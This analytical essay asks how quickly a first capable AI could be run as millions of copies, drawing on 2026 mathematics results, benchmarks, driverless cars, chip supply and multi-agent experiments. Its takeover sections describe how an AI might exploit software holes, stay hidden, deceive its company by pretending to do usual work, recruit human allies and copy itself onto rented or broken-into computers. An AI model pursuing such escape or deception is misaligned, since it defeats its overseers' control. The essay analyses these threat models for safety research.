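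These cases are few and not a random sample, so they cannot establish a typical lag. They do suggest that the lag has shrunk because new systems need less new hardware. In 1945 somebody had to build every additional computer, and in 1997 nobody else had Deep Blue's chips. A new language model runs on much the same chips as the one before it, in data centres that already exist. The present state of the industry therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than the history of the calculator does.

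### Mathematics in 2026

In research mathematics, AI went from isolated successes to producing results in bulk in less than a year. In January 2026, AI systems needed little human help to solve one of the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. It was a minor problem that few people had worked on.

By the start of August, OpenAI had solved ten problems whose main results, by its account, had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company said each had cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported spending $100,000 on tokens searching for weaknesses in cryptography.

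In September, OpenAI used a large group of agents to prove a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released 722 manuscripts of results from an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results. Almost all came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

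*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release. OpenAI had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Ninety were on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and at least three were worthy of a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize. Forty-two percent of the problems had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

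This time the cost of the failures can be estimated, because OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and roughly one in eleven produced a result. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, including the failures makes each result about eleven times as expensive, or $1,100 to $11,000. Counting only the problems the model solved completely, the price is $1,700 to $17,000. Failed attempts may well have run for longer, which would raise both ranges. Even the highest figure is a small fraction of a mathematician's annual salary, so results of this kind still became cheap very quickly.

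In this sequence, solving the next problem of similar difficulty became cheap. That is not strictly a fall in the price of one task, because nobody needs to prove the same theorem twice. OpenAI also chose which problems to try, and a list of 4,000 problems probably includes many that were open mainly because few people had tried them.

Mathematics suits this kind of bulk production unusually well. A proof is text, so the work needs no equipment except computers. A wrong attempt wastes only computing time, and where there is a Lean proof, a computer can pick out the one success among many failures. Where there isn't, people still have to read the arguments, and the errors took longer to find. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

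### Being right once and being right every time

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the same month, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. The best models still made mistakes on a question that shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

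The questions come in families of four, which test the same skill with small changes to the wording or the picture. The top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on the usual measure, which is how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues' stricter score gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but more than 29 behind on the strict score.

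Small error rates add up in this way whenever a job has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a job with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent can do better if it notices its mistakes and tries again, but some mistakes recur on every try. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its accuracy on single tries would have given it sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did better because it nearly always failed on the same questions, and repeating those would not have helped.

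About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. Longer thinking did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the thinking effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. This is a bad sign for physical work, which requires a machine to see what it is doing.

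The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked them each question sixteen times. Four people each tried the original version of every question, without a calculator or other tools, and were right 91% of the time.

The reliability lag on such questions may also be short. On the strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and Fable 5.2 scored 74%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%. The evidence looks less encouraging for longer jobs with tools. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI agents by Rabanser and others, which found that consistency had improved more slowly than accuracy.

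### The driverless car

Driving is the clearest case of a long delay. In 2005 the US Defense Department's research agency held a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert, and five driverless vehicles finished it. By 2010 Google's cars had covered 140,000 miles, mostly on Californian roads, with someone at the wheel ready to take over. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in a Google car through Austin, Texas. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

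Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. That is mass service by most standards, though still a tiny share of American car journeys. It came 21 years after the desert race and 11 years after the ride in Austin. Reliability was no longer the obvious problem. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

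Hardware explains part of the delay. Waymo can copy its driving software to every car it owns, but each additional robotaxi is a vehicle with expensive sensors, which somebody has to build, charge, clean and repair. A company that rents out a language model needs chips too, but it can use the same chips for different tasks, such as mathematics and writing software.

Rare situations explain more of the delay. Most driving is routine, but a self-driving car that handles 99% of it is useless as a taxi without someone inside to deal with the rest. In the autumn of 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Engineers can simulate many such situations, but only the ones they think of.

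Mistakes on the road also have far worse consequences than mistakes in a proof. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main American competitor, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Because one accident can do so much damage to a company, companies expand slowly and gather evidence as they go. That evidence takes time to gather because driving in the United States causes roughly one death every 80 million miles. Even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to compare death rates precisely.

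Finally, a regulator can stop the whole fleet at once. After the incidents at the construction site, California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

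### Which parts of a takeover would become cheap

Yudkowsky and Soares's rule works best for tasks such as calculation, board games, proofs and much of programming, where the results are digital and quick to check, little is lost if an attempt fails, and the computers are already in place. It works badly for tasks that need new equipment, or that go wrong in rare situations where even the first mistake does damage.

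A takeover would include both kinds. Finding security holes in software, which an AI might need to do to escape or to seize other computers, is close to the mathematical kind. Genewein and colleagues mention that an OpenAI system found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand holes in Linux that could each have let an attacker with limited access to a machine gain more. Most servers run Linux. An AI can look for such holes on a private copy of the program, where failures go unnoticed, and it needs only one that works. Planning and computer-based research could become cheap just as fast.

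Using the hole on somebody else's computer is different, because the owner may notice a failed attempt. An AI trying to stay hidden would have to take many actions in a row without being detected, so its task would be closer to what the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam* measures than to a search for proofs. It could practise some of those actions on copies of the target's software, but it could not rehearse how governments, armies and companies would react to an attempt at world takeover, because nobody has a realistic simulation of that. The first real attempt might also be the only one, whereas Waymo had years of practice with a human ready to take the wheel.

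In other ways a takeover would be easier than running a taxi service. The AI would not need a permit or the trust of paying customers, and it would have to succeed only once. An AI that did not care about people could also tolerate accidents that would bankrupt Waymo, provided they did not lead anyone to stop it. So regulation and the need to avoid accidents explain some of the delay in driverless cars, but they don't give much reason to expect a similar delay in a takeover. Physical equipment and unforeseen situations are stronger reasons to expect one.

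The price estimates all concern a fixed level of ability, such as scoring 75% on a particular exam. That is the right measure for work that stays equally hard, but defending a computer network gets harder as attackers improve, and attacking it gets harder as defenders do. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for such contests in their forecast of cheap AI work. Both sides may need the newest and most expensive models, and may use far more of them as prices fall. An attack that costs a thousandth of what it did three years ago is of little use if defenders have since used better models to find and fix the weaknesses it exploits.

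This limits how far the rule applies to the step from one capable AI to a million instances. It gives good reason to expect that copies of a newly trained model will be affordable soon after the first one works, unless each copy needs a lot of expensive inference, but much less reason to expect that a plan which works in a data centre will soon work reliably outside one, against people trying to stop it.

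## How many copies can run at once

A developer can usually run a great many copies of a new model as soon as it works, because training the model takes far more computing than running one copy. By the rough figures in Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at the level of GPT-4 trains on about ten trillion tokens. One copy producing 40 tokens a second would take about 8,000 years to produce that many. To finish training within months, the developer needs a huge number of chips, which it can then use to run copies.

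According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Those chips can serve many users at once from a single loaded set of weights. For the calculations here, each conversation or task counts as an instance, even when several share the same chips.

### The calculation

The number of instances is the computing rate available, divided by the rate that one instance needs:

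headcount = C / (2 × N × s)

C is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform per second. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token, which in many models are only some of the total. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. s is the number of tokens an instance produces per second.

Suppose a model took 5×10^26 operations to train, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. If training lasted 100 days, the chips carried out about 5.8×10^19 operations a second. If the model has 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters and each instance produces 40 tokens a second, an instance needs 8×10^12 operations a second, so the chips can run about 7 million instances at once. The training time, model size and speed are round numbers chosen for illustration, not facts about Grok 4. If the model had ten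 times as many active parameters, the chips could run about 700,000 instances.

The real total would be lower, because chips do less arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. To produce a token, a chip has to read the active weights from its memory, and reading is slow. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can read about 3.3 terabytes a second. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, it can read them about 33 times a second, and the arithmetic for 33 tokens uses less than 1% of the chip's capacity. Companies use more of that capacity by serving many users with each reading of the weights. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each conversation, which gets longer as an agent works.

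Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that companies get 5% to 30% of a chip's rated speed when they run a model. If training achieved 40%, which would be good, the estimate of 7 million instances falls to between 900,000 and 5.4 million.

### Estimates for real companies

Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running.

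At a tenth of their rated speed, OpenAI's chips could have run about 21 million instances of the illustrative model, and all the AI chips in the world could have run 150 to 200 million. OpenAI actually ran fewer, because it also needs chips for research and training, and GPT-5 may be larger than the illustrative model. Epoch AI estimated from the company's hardware and the number of messages people sent that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day around September 2025. That is 220 million tokens a second, enough for 5.5 million instances at 40 tokens a second each.

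This is far more than the guess of about 200,000 GPT-5 instances for August 2025 in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On Epoch AI's token estimate, each of those instances would have had to produce about 1,100 tokens a second, far faster than GPT-5 writes. Yudkowsky and Soares may have counted copies of the weights, each serving many users, or they may have guessed low. A higher figure would help their argument that large numbers of copies are easy to come by.

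Amodei describes the AI he expects within a few years as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine how a national security adviser would react if 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Amodei does not explain how he arrived at 50 million, but 5 million instances working at ten times human speed would do about that much work. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, gives a similar total. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on only 6% of its computing power.

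### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In Amodei's scenario, every AI is cleverer than any human, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from their numbers. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* avoids this problem by assuming AIs that are no more capable than people, each able to do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer.

Karnofsky supposes that somebody builds the first such AI in about 2036, that training it takes 10^30 operations, and that each instance needs 10^14 operations a second. He based these assumptions on a report by Ajeya Cotra. The computation used for training would be enough to run one instance for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computers that trained the AI to run several hundred million instances for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed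 forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same computers could run more than a billion instances at once.

Karnofsky thinks the number of AIs could then grow, because they could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more instances on each one. Their population might soon reach billions. He argues that if so many AIs with human skills were trying to disempower humanity, they would threaten civilisation even if none of them was a genius.

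Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find somewhere safe from people trying to switch off their servers, for instance by getting human allies to rent property for them or by pretending to do their usual work for the company. He does not think running only a few AIs would solve the problem either. If most of the world's computers were not running AIs, one that escaped could rent or break into some of them, copy itself and use the copies to earn the money for more.

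Karnofsky's starting population is too high for any AI a company could build today, because the training run he imagines is 2,000 times the size of the one in the example above. Seven million human-level AIs would be more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, but only about 0.14% of the working-age population. At present, then, the argument depends on how fast the AIs could multiply after the first day and on whether they would act together, which Karnofsky assumes.

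### If the first dangerous system is expensive to run

All these estimates assume that each instance of the new model needs about as much computing as an instance of an ordinary one. Ord objects that this may be wrong if the developer relies on longer thinking instead of a better-trained model. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. If the first dangerous system needs 1,000 times as much computing per task as the model in the example, 7 million instances become 7,000. The developer could instead keep all 7 million running and let each take 1,000 times as long, but together they would do no more work per day than the 7,000.

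A developer might take this route because, by Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training, so a thousandfold increase is worth about 126 times as much training. To do that much training in the same 100 days, the developer in the example would need about 18 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Longer thinking could therefore produce a dangerous ability years before anyone could train a model that has it without the extra thinking.

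A developer that did have 18 million chips could run about 80 million instances, compared with 7,000 by the other route. This assumes the developer used the extra training compute in the usual way, partly on a larger model and partly on more data, which would give the model about 11 times as many active parameters.

A factor of 1,000 is plausible. Ord notes that OpenAI has shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model at the time, o1-mini. But 1,000 is probably too high as an average, because some tasks need less thinking than others. If only one task in 100 needs 1,000 times as much computing and the rest need no extra, the average task needs about 11 times as much, and the chips can run roughly 650,000 instances.

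The shortage would also shrink as costs fell. How quickly depends on whether the developer also gets more chips:

| What improves | Growth per year | Instances after 1 year | After 2 years | Years to reach 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, on the same chips | 3× | 21,000 | 63,000 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms and chips, on a fixed budget | 4× | 28,000 | 112,000 | 5.0 |
| Algorithms, chips and spending | 10× | 70,000 | 700,000 | 3.0 |
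| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 13× | 91,000 | 1.2 million | 2.7 |

The first three rates come from Genewein and colleagues, and the last is the average fall in prices that Epoch AI measured. Prices fall fastest just after a first success, so the number of instances might rise more in the first year than in the last row. An AI hiding on stolen computers would be closer to the first row.

Ord also describes a way to shorten the wait. A developer can have the compute-intensive system solve many problems, then train a new model to reach the same answers without the long thinking. Google DeepMind used a version of this method for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. With its search through possible moves, the final program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without the search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a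 professional. So the method can greatly reduce the computing needed to use an ability, but in this case much of the superhuman strength still came from the search. Ord says it is not clear how well the method would work for language models.

This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a million instances would come soon. If the number of instances starts at 7,000 and grows tenfold a year, it reaches a million in about two years. If it grows fourfold a year, it takes about three and a half years. Both periods are short by historical standards, but much longer than it takes to start up a data centre.

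Ord thinks the delay could be useful. The first human-level systems might cost more to run than people's wages, which would give researchers time to study them and show them to world leaders before the systems had much effect on the world. But this applies only if the danger depends on running a very large number of copies, since 7,000 would be more than enough if a few could be dangerous.

### What limits growth after the first day

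Once the developer's own chips are all in use, an AI could spread only to somebody else's computers. At the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, seven to nine times as many as OpenAI had. An AI that started with all of OpenAI's chips and then obtained every other one would still have increased its number of copies less than tenfold. In practice it would get far fewer chips, because most are already in use. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that chips were so scarce that the price of renting them had risen by about 30% that year.

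After that, growth depends on how fast factories can make chips. The computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the number of instances grew at the same rate, a hundredfold increase would take about five years.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains why production cannot simply speed up to meet demand. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and on high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All of them have to expand together, because the slowest to expand limits how many chips can be made.

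Memory was probably the tightest limit going into 2026. Running a model often depends more on how fast chips can read from memory than on how fast they can calculate, so a memory shortage directly limits the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, AI chips took more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory made in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. So little went to other uses that AI companies could get much more only if manufacturers made more. The same manufacturers supply memory for smartphones, cars and games consoles, and Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips drove up prices in all of those industries in 2025.

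New chips also need electricity and funding. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had about as much power capacity as New York State uses at its peak. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, they could keep up that pace only if total spending more than doubled every year. That would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

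Using existing chips more efficiently can get around some of these limits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms, together with rising spending, increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. They calculate that a decade of such growth would make it possible to run more instances than there are people on Earth for every one that can run today. They warn that more advanced AIs might each need much more computing power, and that companies may use much of the growth for research instead of running models. Spending would also have to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 10,000-fold over the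 decade.

### An instance is not a person

Even with an accurate count of instances, we would still have to estimate how much human work each one could do. Epoch AI tried two ways of doing this. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. An instance that produces 40 tokens a second around the clock produces 14 times as many in a day. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a human an hour. By that measure, an instance does the work of between 0.4 and 4 people.

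Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and 300 million. The 7 million instances in the earlier example are a different quantity, and the match is a coincidence. Another common method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

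These numbers apply only to tasks the AI can already do. If a model cannot do some part of a job, a company with 7 million instances of it still needs a person to do that part. Sienicki and Sienicki add that useful work often takes local information, special tools or somebody's permission, none of which comes with another copy of the weights. Copies may also share weaknesses. A trick that fools one instance will probably fool many others, whereas humans are more varied.

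Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the comparison with people is poor, and say in the supplement that they put little weight on it. Comparing headcounts overestimates AIs while each still needs human help with parts of its work, and will underestimate them if they become as capable as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

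## What many copies add to one

Running millions of copies of a model gives a company a new ability only if the copies can do something together that one cannot. They can all attempt the same task separately, in the hope that one succeeds, or divide the task and work as a team. In 2026 researchers tried both, with up to 10,000 agents at once. On some tasks, using more agents made up for a lack of individual ability, but the gain from each extra agent usually shrank quickly.

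### Trying the same task many times

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, a 95% chance takes about three million attempts. A leading company could run that many instances, so even a very unreliable AI might eventually get something right. But if the chance is zero, more attempts won't help, and nobody can tell from a few thousand failures whether the chance is tiny or zero.

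Copies of one model are also far from independent, because they share weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always failed on the same questions. Suppose a model always solves the same one of 100 problems and never solves the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but 300 copies will solve no more problems than one copy.

Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. A computer can do this for a proof in Lean. If 100 independent answers each have a 1% chance of being right, at least one probably is, but a person who can't check them and picks one at random still has only a 1% chance of being right. Voting helps only if the agents tend to be right. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 independent agents is right about 98% of the time if each agent is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

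Many tasks have a score instead of a pass or fail, and the best score improves slowly as the number of attempts grows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 12 long tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The tasks included writing fast code for AI chips, formalising a proof and exploiting a browser flaw. About 100 agents worked separately on each task for 12 hours, and a program scored their results. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 agents achieved.

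If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of a large number of attempts is roughly:

average + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

The best result improves slowly as the number of attempts grows. The best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Reaching 3.5 takes about 2,700 attempts, and reaching 4.5 takes about 190,000. A better model has a higher average, so its first attempt may beat the weaker model's best.

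### Dividing the work

A team can do better than separate attempts because its members build on one another's results. But some steps have to wait for others, and this limits how much a larger team can speed up the work. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If f is the share of the work that N workers can do at the same time, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

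Suppose a project would take one instance 1,000 hours, and 50 of those hours are steps that must be done one after another. Ten instances finish in 145 hours, 100 in about 60 hours and 1,000 in about 51 hours. A million instances still need 50 hours, so adding the last 999,000 shortens the project by less than an hour.

The law assumes a fixed project, but people with more workers often take on bigger projects, in which a larger share of the work can be divided. It also assumes that dividing the work takes no extra effort, so it overestimates how much large teams speed things up. A faster model can shorten the 50 hours if they consist of thinking, but not if they consist of waiting for a cell culture to grow.

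*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system in which more than a thousand agent sessions wrote and tested code for graphics chips. The agents queued to measure how fast their code ran, even though the chips were only about 13% busy, because each measurement reserved a chip while slower preparation went on elsewhere. After the researchers moved most of that preparation out of the queue and restarted the system, it tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same chips. Adding agents would probably have made the queue longer, though the evidence is indirect because the researchers changed several things at once and never varied the number of agents.

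### The mathematical projects of 2026

The year's best-known examples of many agents working on one problem came from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

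An employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. In one session it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In another it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are instances that a main agent starts and directs. Two subagents developed the key ideas, with ideas contributed by 13 others. Thirty, half the team, looked for new ideas and found none, and nobody could have known in advance which ones would fail. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens.

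Dozens of Claude agents worked together to translate a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to Anthropic, the first teams had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Their work supplied only about 7% of the substantial lines in the final version.

The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorems still to prove and shows which depend on which. An agent could choose a theorem from the map and prove it without knowing how the others were proving theirs. The agents finished in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens and writing 13 million lines of Lean. This was close to an ideal job for a large team because the overall plan already existed, the pieces were clearly separate, and a computer could check each one.

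The Navier–Stokes project had no finished plan. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. It put groups of agents to work on all the problems still open and on some easier questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

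One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid, starting from smooth motion, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, which asks a similar question about fluids with friction, and gave them the Euler result. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

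A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann zeta bound | About 60 | A day and a half, after a failed first session | 31 million, including the first session |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not given separately |
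| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion |
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion |

If the 10,000 agents produced all 130 billion tokens, they averaged 13 million each, or about 41 tokens a second. They also sent about 270 messages each, roughly one every 20 minutes. The whole zeta project used about as many tokens as two or three of these agents did.

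The agents also started from a great deal of human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing the strategy behind the proof. They built a solution from infinitely many layers and showed that the combined fluid reaches unlimited speed. But the prize problem requires the outside force on the fluid to be smooth, and theirs was not, so the agents had to find a way to make it smooth. The agents' speed is therefore weak evidence of how fast 10,000 agents would solve a problem without such groundwork.

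The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is no evidence about the effect of running many copies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The quotation describes how Alpöge and Claude shared the work, but not how many copies of Claude were used.

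### When scale is part of the first success

In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI had already used 10,000 agents to get its first solution. The project therefore does not fit the rule in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that high volume comes soon after a first success.

This is awkward for the rule, but less so for the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it, that an AI able to take over with a million instances would soon have them. The project is a small example of how soon that can happen. OpenAI had 10,000 agents working with a model it had begun training about a week earlier and was still training.

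The agents used only a small part of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day a year earlier, so the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes are less than 1% of one day's output. If the new model needed about as much computing per token as GPT-5, the same chips could have run several hundred such groups at once. The cost was also modest, in the "millions of dollars" according to OpenAI executives quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

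Genewein and colleagues ask readers to imagine that almost anyone could launch a run like this for a few dollars. If its cost falls fourfold a year, a $6.5 million run will cost about $6 in ten years. Better models may also do the same work with fewer agents. A month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, nearly all of which came from one agent working from one prompt.

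The Navier–Stokes project may not have needed 10,000 agents. During the project, OpenAI also improved the model, supplied the Euler result and shared ideas between groups. It did not report trying the same thing with 100 agents. A smaller group might have succeeded more slowly, or just as fast.

If scale makes the difference, tests of a single instance can miss a dangerous ability. Wang and colleagues warn about this when discussing their browser task, which scores agents from 0 to 16 on how far they get in exploiting a flaw. One agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40. A developer who tested only single agents would have underestimated what the same model could do as a team on the day of its release.

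### How much a bigger team adds

A team of 10,000 is much larger than any in the published experiments that vary team size. The largest team is in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch. The agents could run the original program but not read its code, and had no internet access. Hidden tests then measured how much of the original's behaviour the new version reproduced.

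Across five programs, one agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, eight agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. The experimenters tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, a document converter, where one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%.

With the same model and the same deadline, adding agents improves results, but the gains get smaller. From 1 to 128 agents, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points to the share of pandoc tests passed. From 128 to 1,024, each doubling added about 1.4. If every further doubling also added 1.4 points, passing all the tests would take trillions of agents. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but adding agents looks like a very expensive way to pass the remaining 45% of the tests.

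Large teams did save time. On pandoc, the team of 128 agents took half an hour to pass 30% of the tests, and the team of eight took an hour and a half. The larger team was three times as fast with 16 times as many agents, but the experimenters started the agents one by one, and fewer than half of the 128 were running at the half-hour point.

The teams had no manager, and every agent received the same instructions apart from its name. They shared a code library, a message service and a board for posting discoveries. In the largest teams, agents began to specialise. Some checked work in familiar areas, and others took charge of merging code. With suitable tools, identical copies may therefore develop a division of labour within hours.

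Wang and colleagues also found that dividing agents into small teams worked better than putting them all in one. Ten agents who shared a forum did much better than ten working alone, because they copied what worked and avoided what had already failed. But copying also drew the agents towards the same approach. On all four tasks tested with teams this large, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The researchers ran the large teams only a few times each. The forum also showed those teams only new or unread posts, so a better forum might have helped them.

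The gain from teamwork was largest where single agents rarely succeeded. When the task was to formalise a proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 55. So a team may have a good chance of finishing a task that a single agent has almost no chance of finishing, provided its members can make partial progress and share it.

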